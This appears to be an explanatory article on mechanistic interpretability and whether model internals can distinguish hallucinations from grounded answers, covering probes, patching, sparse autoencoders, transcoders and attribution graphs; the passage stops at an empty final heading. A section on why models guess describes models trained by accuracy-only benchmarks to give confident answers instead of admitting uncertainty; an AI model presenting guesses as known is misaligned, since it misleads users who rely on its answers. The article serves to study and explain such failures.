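# Mechanistic interpretability, and whether a model's internals can tell hallucination from well-grounded reasoning

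## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as hallucination

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by studying the numbers it computes along the way. Much of the field's recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write fluently whether or not they are right, so a reader usually cannot tell a made-up date from a correct one by its wording. Researchers call such fabrications hallucinations. If a network computes something different when it fabricates, a tool that examines its internal numbers might catch the error before anyone relies on it. Whether such a difference exists depends partly on how the network works and partly on what counts as hallucination.

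### From a question to the next word

Suppose a user types "Albert Einstein's birthday is" and a language model continues with "March 14". Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that produces text one small piece at a time.

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The cuts can fall in odd places. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DEEPSEEK split into D/EEP/SEE/K, which helps to explain why some models miscount the letters in that name. Each token has its own list of numbers, learned in training; a mid-sized model might use 4,096 numbers per token. This list is the starting point of the token's residual stream, a running list of numbers that every later stage of the network reads from and adds to.

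The streams then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, the network multiplies the stream by learned tables of numbers to get three shorter lists, called the query, key and value. It compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, uses the softmax function to turn the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and sums the values in those proportions. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. In the Einstein prompt, attention lets the last token, "is", pick up information from "Einstein" and "birthday".

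The other part of the layer is a feed-forward network, also called an MLP. It handles each token separately and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers in the stream by its own input weights, adds up the products, and passes the total through a simple function that holds most negative values at or near zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation for that token. The neuron then scales a fixed list of output weights by this activation and adds them to the stream. Several studies suggest that feed-forward layers store factual associations, as Naseem (2026) reports in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*. On that account, some neurons respond to a pattern such as Einstein's name, and their output weights add associated information.

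After the last layer, the network compares the final token's stream with each vocabulary token's output list to get a score for that token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "March" might receive 0.95, with the other tokens sharing the remaining 0.05. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again to get the next one.

The model does the same arithmetic for a person whose birthday never appeared in the training text. It still computes a probability for every month, and it will output one of those months unless training has made "I don't know" a more likely continuation.

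An activation is any number, or list of numbers, that the network computes while processing an input. Weights, by contrast, are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. One neuron in layer 20 might have an activation of 3.1 at the token "Einstein" and zero at "is". The list of 4,096 numbers in the stream at "birthday" after that layer is also an activation, and many papers call such a list a hidden state.

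### Features, probes and interventions

One activation out of several thousand rarely means much alone. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about the image-recognition network InceptionV1, proposed that the basic units of a network are features, and that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A direction gives each activation a weight, and the weighted sum measures how strongly the feature is present. For example, a layer with only two activations might have the values (3, 1) at the token "Einstein". If the direction for "scientist" is (0.6, 0.8), the sum is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, so the feature is strongly present. At the token "banana", with activations (1, −0.5), the sum is only 0.2.

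A feature can correspond to a single neuron, but often it does not. Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They suggested that features overlap so that a network can store more of them than it has neurons, an idea known as superposition. Researchers later trained other networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the overlapping features.

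A researcher who already has a property in mind can look for its direction with a probe, a small classifier that is usually linear. To build one for false answers, the researcher gathers a few thousand answers labeled true or false, records the model's activations for each, and fits weights so that the weighted sum of the activations is high for false answers and low for true ones. The probe can then score new answers.

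A successful probe shows that a property correlates with some pattern in the activations, but not that the network uses that pattern. If most of the true answers in the training set concerned famous people, the probe may have learned to detect fame rather than truth. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, recount that many early probing methods lacked proper experimental design and appeared to extract more information from random lists of numbers than from a trained network's representations. This can happen because a flexible enough classifier can learn the task itself, even from inputs that contain very little information.

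Researchers test for a cause by intervening, which means changing an activation while the network runs and observing the effect on the output. The standard method, activation patching, uses a pair of prompts. The researcher runs the model on "Albert Einstein's birthday is" and saves the activations, then runs it on "Marie Curie's birthday is", for which the right answer is November 7. During the second run, the researcher replaces one activation, say the stream at Curie's name after layer 10, with the one saved from the Einstein run. If the answer changes from November to March, Einstein's birth month, that activation carried information the model used to choose the date. If the answer doesn't change, the information either was elsewhere or also reached the output by another route.

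Naseem calls patching the gold standard for deciding which components caused an output, but notes that every candidate location needs its own run and that the number of combinations grows very quickly. A researcher can combine patching and probing by adding a probe's direction to the stream, or removing it, and checking whether the model's answers change as the label implies. Probe papers that omit this step don't show whether the network uses what the probe detects.

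### Reverse-engineering a network

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, coined the phrase "mechanistic interpretability". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he first used it publicly in a series of articles on "circuits" that began in March 2020, and chose it to distinguish this work from saliency methods, which then dominated the study of image networks. A saliency method highlights the parts of an input that most influenced the output. For the Einstein prompt, it would probably highlight "Einstein" and "birthday". This helps show whether a model relied on the wrong word, but doesn't explain how the model gets from those words to the date. By 2020, several studies had also cast doubt on the highlights' reliability.

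Olah and colleagues wanted to explain the steps of a network's computation. They described a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them, and they traced several by hand. In one, a car detector in InceptionV1 draws on features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. They also gave seven lines of evidence that certain neurons detect curves. For one of these, they set a curve detector's weights by hand, based on their account of how it worked, and it behaved much like the original neurons. They argued that such claims are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change.

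Two years later, Olah made the comparison with software explicit in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note from June 2022. A programmer who has only a program's compiled file, with no source code or variable names, can still work out what it does, though slowly. In Olah's comparison, the network's weights correspond to the compiled program, its architecture to the processor, its activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable. Olah favours this approach because nobody can check a network's behaviour on every possible input, and a saliency map describes its behaviour only near one input, whereas the weights are a finite description of what the network does on all inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, describes the most ambitious goal as a complete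 specification of the network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode.

The term "mechanistic interpretability" has since come to be used more loosely. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish a narrow technical sense, which requires research to identify causal mechanisms inside the network, from a broad sense that covers any inspection of a model's internals. Probes count only in the broad sense, and language researchers were publishing work on them as early as 2016, before the term existed. Much of the work on detecting hallucinations from activations uses probes, which can detect a false answer without explaining how it arose.

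### What counts as a hallucination

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. With general-purpose chatbots, which often work without a source document, it came to mean a fluent statement that is factually wrong. In their example of how these definitions conflict, a model receives a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and when asked for his address, it replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher would call that reply a hallucination, but a researcher who tests general knowledge would not.

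Surveys usually divide hallucinations into two types. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with world knowledge or cannot be verified against it, from faithfulness hallucinations, which include cases where a model contradicts its own earlier output. Other surveys separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the supplied text, from extrinsic ones, which go beyond it. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these schemes only partly overlap and that the lack of a common framework makes test results harder to compare.

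It helps anyone studying a model's internals to distinguish whether an answer is true from whether it is grounded, meaning that it is based on information the model had.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Recalled truth: Einstein's birthday is March 14 | Learned falsehood: people use only a tenth of their brains, repeated from the training text |
| **Not grounded** | Lucky guess: "September 10" for an obscure person who happens to have been born that day | Invention: a wrong date for an obscure person |

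The invented answer in the table has a real counterpart. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. The real date is in autumn. Invented answers often vary like this, and some researchers reserve the word "confabulation" for those that do. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as ones the model gives without sufficient knowledge, which makes them arbitrary or mutually inconsistent when someone repeats the question. A falsehood learned from training text tends to stay the same across attempts, because the text repeated it. A strong association with the subject of a question can also lead the model to give the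 same false answer repeatedly.

Competing definitions of hallucination cover different cells. OpenAI's researchers define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, which covers the right-hand column. They also mention a common alternative, text with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, which covers the bottom row. Kalai and colleagues can treat the two as interchangeable in their mathematics only because they assume error-free training data, which empties the cell for learned falsehoods, but real training data contain errors. The broadest definition counts any fluent answer that the model presents as known but that is false or unsupported, which leaves out only the recalled truth. This definition suits research on model internals best, since the same computation may well produce both lucky guesses and inventions, and a person relying on the model would want a warning about both.

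Liu and colleagues propose a more formal definition. Whoever runs a test should state a reference world (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when sources disagree). An output is then a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under those choices. In a summarization task, the article is the reference world, so a summary saying that a company beat analysts' expectations is a hallucination if the article says the company missed them. The claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature is a hallucination even though the model was given no document, because the real winner was Jon Fosse.

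In Liu and colleagues' third case, a model has access to a document stating that Freedonia is a fictional country with no capital. The model nevertheless names a capital, "Freedstadt", and adds that Freedonia has two million inhabitants. Liu and colleagues label the capital false and the population "unknown", so the population figure alone would not count as a hallucination, even though the model clearly made it up. Their definition usefully makes test designers say what they are measuring, but it sorts answers by truth and ignores grounding, which internal signals are most likely to reflect.

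### Three kinds of ground

An answer can rest on a stored fact, on a supplied document, or on reasoning that the model actually carried out. Einstein's birthday is a stored fact, which the model can reproduce from its weights because the training text repeated it. The earnings summary should rest on the supplied article, and the relevant failure is that the model departs from that article, perhaps towards something it learned in training.

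Letter counting illustrates grounding in reasoning. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to reply with only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write out its reasoning first, spelled the name letter by letter, checked each one and arrived at 1. If the spelled-out steps produced the count, the answer is grounded in them. But a model can also reach an answer in some other way and write plausible steps around it, and the text looks similar in both cases.

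Experiments on hallucination usually test one of these grounds at a time. A signal that shows whether a network has stored facts about a person may not show whether it followed a document, and neither result is much evidence about a ten-step calculation.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argued in September 2025 that language models hallucinate because of how developers train and grade them.

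The first stage of training, pretraining, fits a model to a vast body of text by rewarding it for predicting the next token. Kalai and colleagues compare producing correct statements with an apparently easier job, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. The sorting test draws half its items from the training data, assumed correct, and half at random from E. Any language model can take this test, if one accepts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. They prove that

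error rate when generating ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how far the total probability that the model puts on the accepted statements departs from their true share of the text. The argument is short. Every error that the model wrongly accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates such errors at least as often as they turn up in the random half of the test. Valid statements that it wrongly rejects have low probabilities, and if δ is small the model must still place about the right total on the low-probability region. Valid statements are too few to absorb that total, so most of it falls on errors. The factor of 2 appears because each half supplies only half of the test.

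Birthdays illustrate the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and no pattern in the text lets a model tell which date is right for someone it has no data on. Under simplifying assumptions, a pretrained model's hallucination rate should be at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Countries' capitals appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong.

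Later training could in principle teach a model to say "I don't know", but it does so incompletely. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to most tests giving no credit for abstaining. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

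| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |

o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, though it makes almost three times as many errors. If each wrong answer loses a point, the order reverses, with o4-mini at −51 per hundred questions and the other model at −4. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) recommend stating such penalties in the question itself. If a right answer earns one point and an error loses three, a guess raises the expected score only when it is more than 75% likely to be correct, and a model can adjust to that.

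Liu and colleagues object that a model can get better at judging when to abstain without correcting its wrong picture of the world. For example, a web-browsing agent that has failed to detect a "Submit" button may admit that it is unsure how to proceed, but it still hasn't submitted the form. They would also reserve the word "hallucination" for mistaken representations, excluding cases where a model has internal signs of uncertainty but training has taught it to sound confident. That exclusion is hard to apply from the model's output alone, because both cases can produce the same sentence.

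The disagreement affects terminology more than detection. If scoring pushes models to guess, some trace of their uncertainty may remain in the activations even when the wording no longer shows it, and a probe could look for that trace. This account gives less reason to expect one when a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, because the model had no need to guess.

### Scoring a detector

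Papers on hallucination detection mostly report one figure, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucination higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. Here are five invented cases, where a higher score means a stronger warning.

| Answer | Detector's score | True? | Grounded? |
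|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up title of a dissertation | 0.9 | No | No |
| Obscure person's birthday, guessed correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Made-up meaning of an acronym | 0.6 | No | No |
| Einstein's birthday | 0.4 | Yes | Yes |
| Capital of Kenya | 0.2 | Yes | Yes |

Two answers are false and three are true, which makes six pairs of one false and one true answer. The dissertation title scores higher than all three true answers. The acronym scores higher than two of them but lower than the guessed birthday. The detector therefore ranks five of the six pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.83.

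The figure is calculated from pairs, so it does not depend on how common hallucinations are, and a user cannot work out from it how many alarms will be false. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of correct answers. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinations, it raises 40 correct alarms and 190 false ones.

The AUROC also depends on how the answers are labeled. The pair that the detector got wrong in the table includes the lucky guess, which is labeled correct because it is true. If the five answers are labeled by grounding instead, the guessed birthday joins the two fabrications, the detector orders every pair correctly, and its AUROC is 1.0. A test that grades answers against a key, as SimpleQA does, measures only whether they are true, so it would give this detector 0.83 on these five answers even though the detector ranks them perfectly by grounding.

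## The view that an answer can be traced step by step

An AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks answers. Some researchers want to know how the model arrived at them. They think a neural network computes with parts that people can find, name and test, and that someone with the right tools could trace an answer from the question to the first word of the reply. On this view, a fabricated answer has a visibly different cause inside the network from one that rests on a stored fact or a chain of inferences.

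Chris Olah, Jack Lindsey, Emmanuel Ameisen, Joshua Batson and their colleagues at Anthropic developed the best-known tools for tracing a model's answer step by step. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, made the case for interpretability to general readers in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. Amodei argues that ordinary software does something because a programmer wrote it in, whereas developers grow a language model through training and can't say why it picks one word over another or why it occasionally makes a mistake. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan highly likely to find a wide range of faults, and bet strongly that the field would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic also aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that its interpretability team has since moved towards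 nearer-term safety work.

Tracing an answer takes much more work than using a probe, but a probe can only look for a property that a researcher already has in mind. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expect that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest step, and that it will get harder as models grow more capable. They compare their method to a microscope, which can show people things they had not thought to look for. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending the goal of full understanding, likewise argues that knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on.

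### Separating overlapping features

Tracing an answer step by step requires identifiable parts, and neurons looked like poor candidates. Amodei recalls that when Anthropic's researchers began studying language models in 2021, they found some neurons that stood for a single word or concept, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture. According to the superposition hypothesis, neurons respond to mixtures because the model compresses features by having them share neurons, which does little harm as long as only a few of those features are present at once.

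A layer with only two activations can store three features, "Texas", "banana" and "rhyme", by giving them directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only "Texas" is present, at strength 2, the activations are (2, 0). The weighted sums for the three directions are then 2, −1 and −1, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If "Texas" and "banana" are both present at strength 2, the activations are (1, 1.73) and the sums are 1, 1 and −2. The layer still picks out the right two features, but at half their strength. Texts that mention both Texas and bananas are rare enough that storing the extra feature is worth this error. However, the first activation changes with all three features, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

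Amodei suspects that even a small model contains a billion or more concepts. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its early evidence for superposition, the idea that these concepts overlap.

To undo the overlap, a sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list f, with one entry for each feature in a large dictionary. It then tries to rebuild x from f alone:

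f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and each column of D holds the direction for one feature. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalizes feature activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers usually fix the length of each direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by pairing tiny feature activations with very long directions, without becoming any sparser.

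In the two-activation layer, the list (1, 1.73) has more than one exact description. It equals 2 × "Texas" plus 2 × "banana", but it also equals 3 × "Texas" plus 3 × "banana" plus 1 × "rhyme", because the three directions sum to zero. Both descriptions have zero reconstruction error, but the penalty is 4λ for the first and 7λ for the second, so training favours the first. The method therefore assumes that the description with the fewest active features is the one that matches what the network represents.

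Researchers name the autoencoder's features by reading the passages of text on which each feature is most active, or by having another language model read them. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Autoencoders have found some quite specific concepts, such as music genres that express discontent. When researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude 3 Sonnet brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations, which is good evidence that the feature affects the output and that its label is roughly right.

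### Building a model that people can read

A sparse autoencoder lists the features present at one point in a network but doesn't show how one feature leads to another. Between "Dallas" and "Texas" there may be several feed-forward layers, each with thousands of neurons that each respond to many concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a variant called a transcoder, which learns to predict a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input, rather than rebuild its own input as an autoencoder does. The transcoder can then replace the layer, with features in place of neurons.

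Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. Let xₖ be the stream at layer k and yₗ the true feed-forward output at layer l. Then

aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖxₖ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗa₁ + D₂ₗa₂ + … + Dₗₗaₗ

Here aₖ lists the feature activations at layer k, Eₖ holds the features' input weights, and Dₖₗ holds the weights with which features at layer k write to layer l. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves higher values unchanged. The loss again has a reconstruction term and a sparsity term:

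loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(s · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

The second sum runs over every feature i in every layer, dᵢ is the list of all its output weights, and s is a constant. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1. Once a feature is clearly active, making it more active adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the penalty roughly measures how many features are active.

Letting features write to many layers makes explanations shorter. Ameisen and colleagues gave a small 18-layer test model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the explanation contained a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features activating more Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but it hides an interaction that the longer one showed and that may be real, in which Copenhagen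 and Denmark features reinforce each other from layer to layer.

Anthropic mainly studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder for this model had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%.

Ameisen and colleagues replace every feed-forward layer's output with the transcoder's and call the result a replacement model. On its own, it is a rough copy of the original. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement agreed with the original on the most likely next token for about half of a varied set of prompts. The set included only cases where the original was right but less than 80% confident, which left out the easy tokens.

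To study one prompt, researchers correct the copy using a run of the original model. They record the original's attention patterns and hold them fixed, along with the scaling factors that keep the network's numbers in range. Then, at each token and layer, they add an error term equal to the difference between the true feed-forward output and the transcoder's version. This local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, reports both this exact match and the 50% match. The exact match is easy to overvalue, since it would occur even with a terrible transcoder. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoder failed to capture.

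### Drawing the graph

With attention and scaling frozen, the input to each feature is a sum, so researchers can calculate how much each source contributes. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows between nodes. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. An arrow's strength is the source's activation multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on how well the source's output directions line up with the target's input direction after passing through the residual stream and the frozen attention.

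Here is how the sum might work for a feature that raises the probability of the token "Austin", with invented numbers.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "say a capital" | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| A competing feature | 1 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Error terms | | | 0.6 |
| **Total** | | | **4.0** |

If the feature's threshold is 1, it is active at 4.0. Known features contribute 3.4 of that, and the other 0.6 comes from an error term, which represents what the transcoder did not capture. Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a researcher can't trace the 0.6 any further back.

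A full graph is unreadable. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by estimating how much each node influences the output through all possible paths. They take the absolute value of every arrow and rescale the arrows into each node to add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its arrows. If "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", and "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" has strength 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If A is the table of rescaled arrows, the table of total influence is

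B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where A² covers paths of two arrows, A³ paths of three, and I is the identity matrix. Dropping the least influential nodes typically cuts their number by a factor of ten, while the share of the behaviour that the graph explains falls by about 20%.

The remaining graph often still has hundreds of nodes, which researchers group by hand into "supernodes". In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", and three separate features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's first letter mattered for this task, so the researchers merged the three features. Grouping depends on judgment. Ameisen and colleagues tried several automatic methods, but none could produce all the groupings they needed.

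Newer work has automated more of this step. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups components that respond to the same parts of the prompt and push the output in the same direction. One language model then describes each group, and another tries to predict the group's behaviour from the description alone. On a set of questions about state capitals, machine-written descriptions predicted which input words mattered about as well as human-written ones, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted effects on the output better, with an average correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the human-written ones. The comparison slightly favours the machine-written descriptions because the system generates several and keeps the one that scores best.

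### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method by giving Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". A person would get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The model might do the same, or it might have been trained on so many sentences about Dallas and Austin that it goes directly from one to the other, and the output would be identical in both cases.

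The researchers first grouped the features in the graph by meaning. Four features responded most strongly to the exact word "capital". Another also responded to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province, and a sixth responded to phrases for "capital" in several languages. The researchers merged these and a few others into one "capital" group. They also made groups for Dallas and Texas, and two groups that they labeled by effect, "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "say a capital" group raises the probability of capital cities in general.

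The arrows between the groups showed the two-step route. "Dallas" activated "Texas", and "capital" activated "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then raised the probability of the token "Austin", both directly and by activating "say Austin". But direct positive connections from "Dallas" features to "Austin" features showed that the shortcut was also present.

This describes the local replacement model, and Claude 3.5 Haiku itself might work differently. Lindsey and colleagues therefore intervened on the real model, after finalizing their feature labels and groups. They suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation.

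| Group suppressed | Effect on other groups | What the model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fell; "say a capital" barely changed | Other state capitals |
| "capital" | "say a capital" and "say Austin" fell; "Texas" barely changed | |
| "say a capital" | | Words that are not capitals |

The best evidence here is the effect of interventions on the model's output, because that effect can differ from what the graph predicts. To intervene on a feature that writes to many layers, the researchers have to hold the network fixed up to a chosen layer. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that any direct effect on a feature before that layer therefore matches the graph automatically.

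Suppression shows that the model's answer depended on the "Texas" features or on something they affect. The researchers then tested whether those features determined which state's capital the model named. They ran a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas and found a matching graph, with "California" in place of "Texas" and "say Sacramento" in place of "say Austin". When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

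This result is hard to explain if the model had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, because the prompt still contained the word "Dallas" and no reference to California. Later parts of the network evidently find the capital of whichever state these features represent. Swapping in other places also changed the answer, although places that are not US states needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because they fit less naturally into a mechanism for states. Results from these unusually strong interventions call for some caution, since a network pushed far outside its normal range may not behave as it usually does.

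Arora and colleagues provide an independent check. Their automatic system recovered a very similar two-step circuit that earlier work had found in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta. They built their graphs from the model's own neurons, without a transcoder, so the "Texas" step is unlikely to be a by-product of Anthropic's choice of tool.

The Dallas case is simple enough that the researchers could have guessed the mechanism in advance, but they guessed wrong about how the model writes rhymes. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the model ended its second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break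 made the model write a different line that ended in "habit". When the researchers added features for a chosen ending at the same point in a random sample of 25 poems, the model finished its line with that word 70% of the time. A probe could have confirmed this kind of planning only if someone had already thought to look for it.

### Where the tracing stops

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They stress that the figure is imprecise and that the published cases are the successes, a sample biased by what their tools can detect. Those cases show that certain mechanisms exist in one model but give little evidence of how often the model uses them.

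Error terms are one reason for the failures. In one test, the researchers sent Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and had few features that fit such odd input.

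Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much the error terms leave unexplained. The completeness score is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error terms. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output, excluding any that starts at an error term. One representative graph scored 0.80 for completeness but only 0.61 for replacement. With single-layer transcoders, the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. Small gaps add up along a path, so a graph can explain most of each step but leave much of the full path unexplained.

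Attention is a bigger gap, because the method takes the attention patterns from the original run as given. The graph therefore shows what information moved between tokens but not why. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered with (B), 1945. The graph attributed the answer "B" to an active feature that responds to text after "(B)". It left out how the model recognized 1945 as the right year, the only part of the answer that required knowledge. Investigating further by hand, the researchers found three features that seem to mark correct options and that strongly affected the answer, but much of the mechanism remained a guess.

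In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) later introduced a tool for studying individual attention heads, each of which computes one attention pattern. They found that the mechanism for selecting an answer to multiple-choice questions also operates on many other kinds of text. More generally, heads are difficult to label because their behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

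The graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. In one circuit, for example, recognizing a famous name switches off the model's tendency to decline a question. Ameisen and colleagues found the switched-off features by pairing prompts about a famous person with prompts about an unknown person and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair.

Even the visible features can be at the wrong level of detail. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature covered only some of the contexts where the word might appear, and larger transcoders split the concept even more finely. This makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism, since the same step may involve different features each time.

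The arrows may also not describe what happens in the original network. Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in the original and compared the effects on other features with the strengths in the graph. The rank correlation was fairly high, at 0.72. They also made matching changes to the original and to the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged considerably over further layers. A short path in a graph is therefore more trustworthy than a long one. These figures come from the people who built the method, and critics have broader objections to explanations of this kind.

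Tracing an answer also takes a lot of human work. A practiced researcher can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting follow-up experiments. Anthropic says it typically takes a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. At one to two hours each, tracing 1,000 answers would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours and would explain about 250 of them if the one-in-four rate held. No company could check a chatbot's replies this way as users read them. Anthropic (2025) released open-source software that lets anyone make graphs for popular open-weight models, and automatic labeling reduces the human work, but neither fills the gaps in the graphs.

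Long texts are harder still, because the number of nodes grows with every token. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) deals with this by building graphs from features of whole conversational turns. In one test, the researchers had Claude write a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) with twelve paragraphs, each giving a different instruction. They then sent eight queries, each aimed at one paragraph. For instance, a request to multiply 347 by 28 targeted the instruction to solve math problems step by step. In every case, the target paragraph's share of the influence was higher than with a neutral query. Such a graph could help show whether a reply drew on the right part of a document, but it is too coarse to show the steps in between.

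Lindsey and colleagues call their method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to break a model into parts. A newer tool from the same group doesn't produce the full graph and is meant only to identify the intermediate concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds the hidden steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the earlier one. For the Dallas prompt, a tool like this might reveal "Texas", but researchers would have to intervene on the model to show that it used the concept.

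### When an answer counts as reasoned

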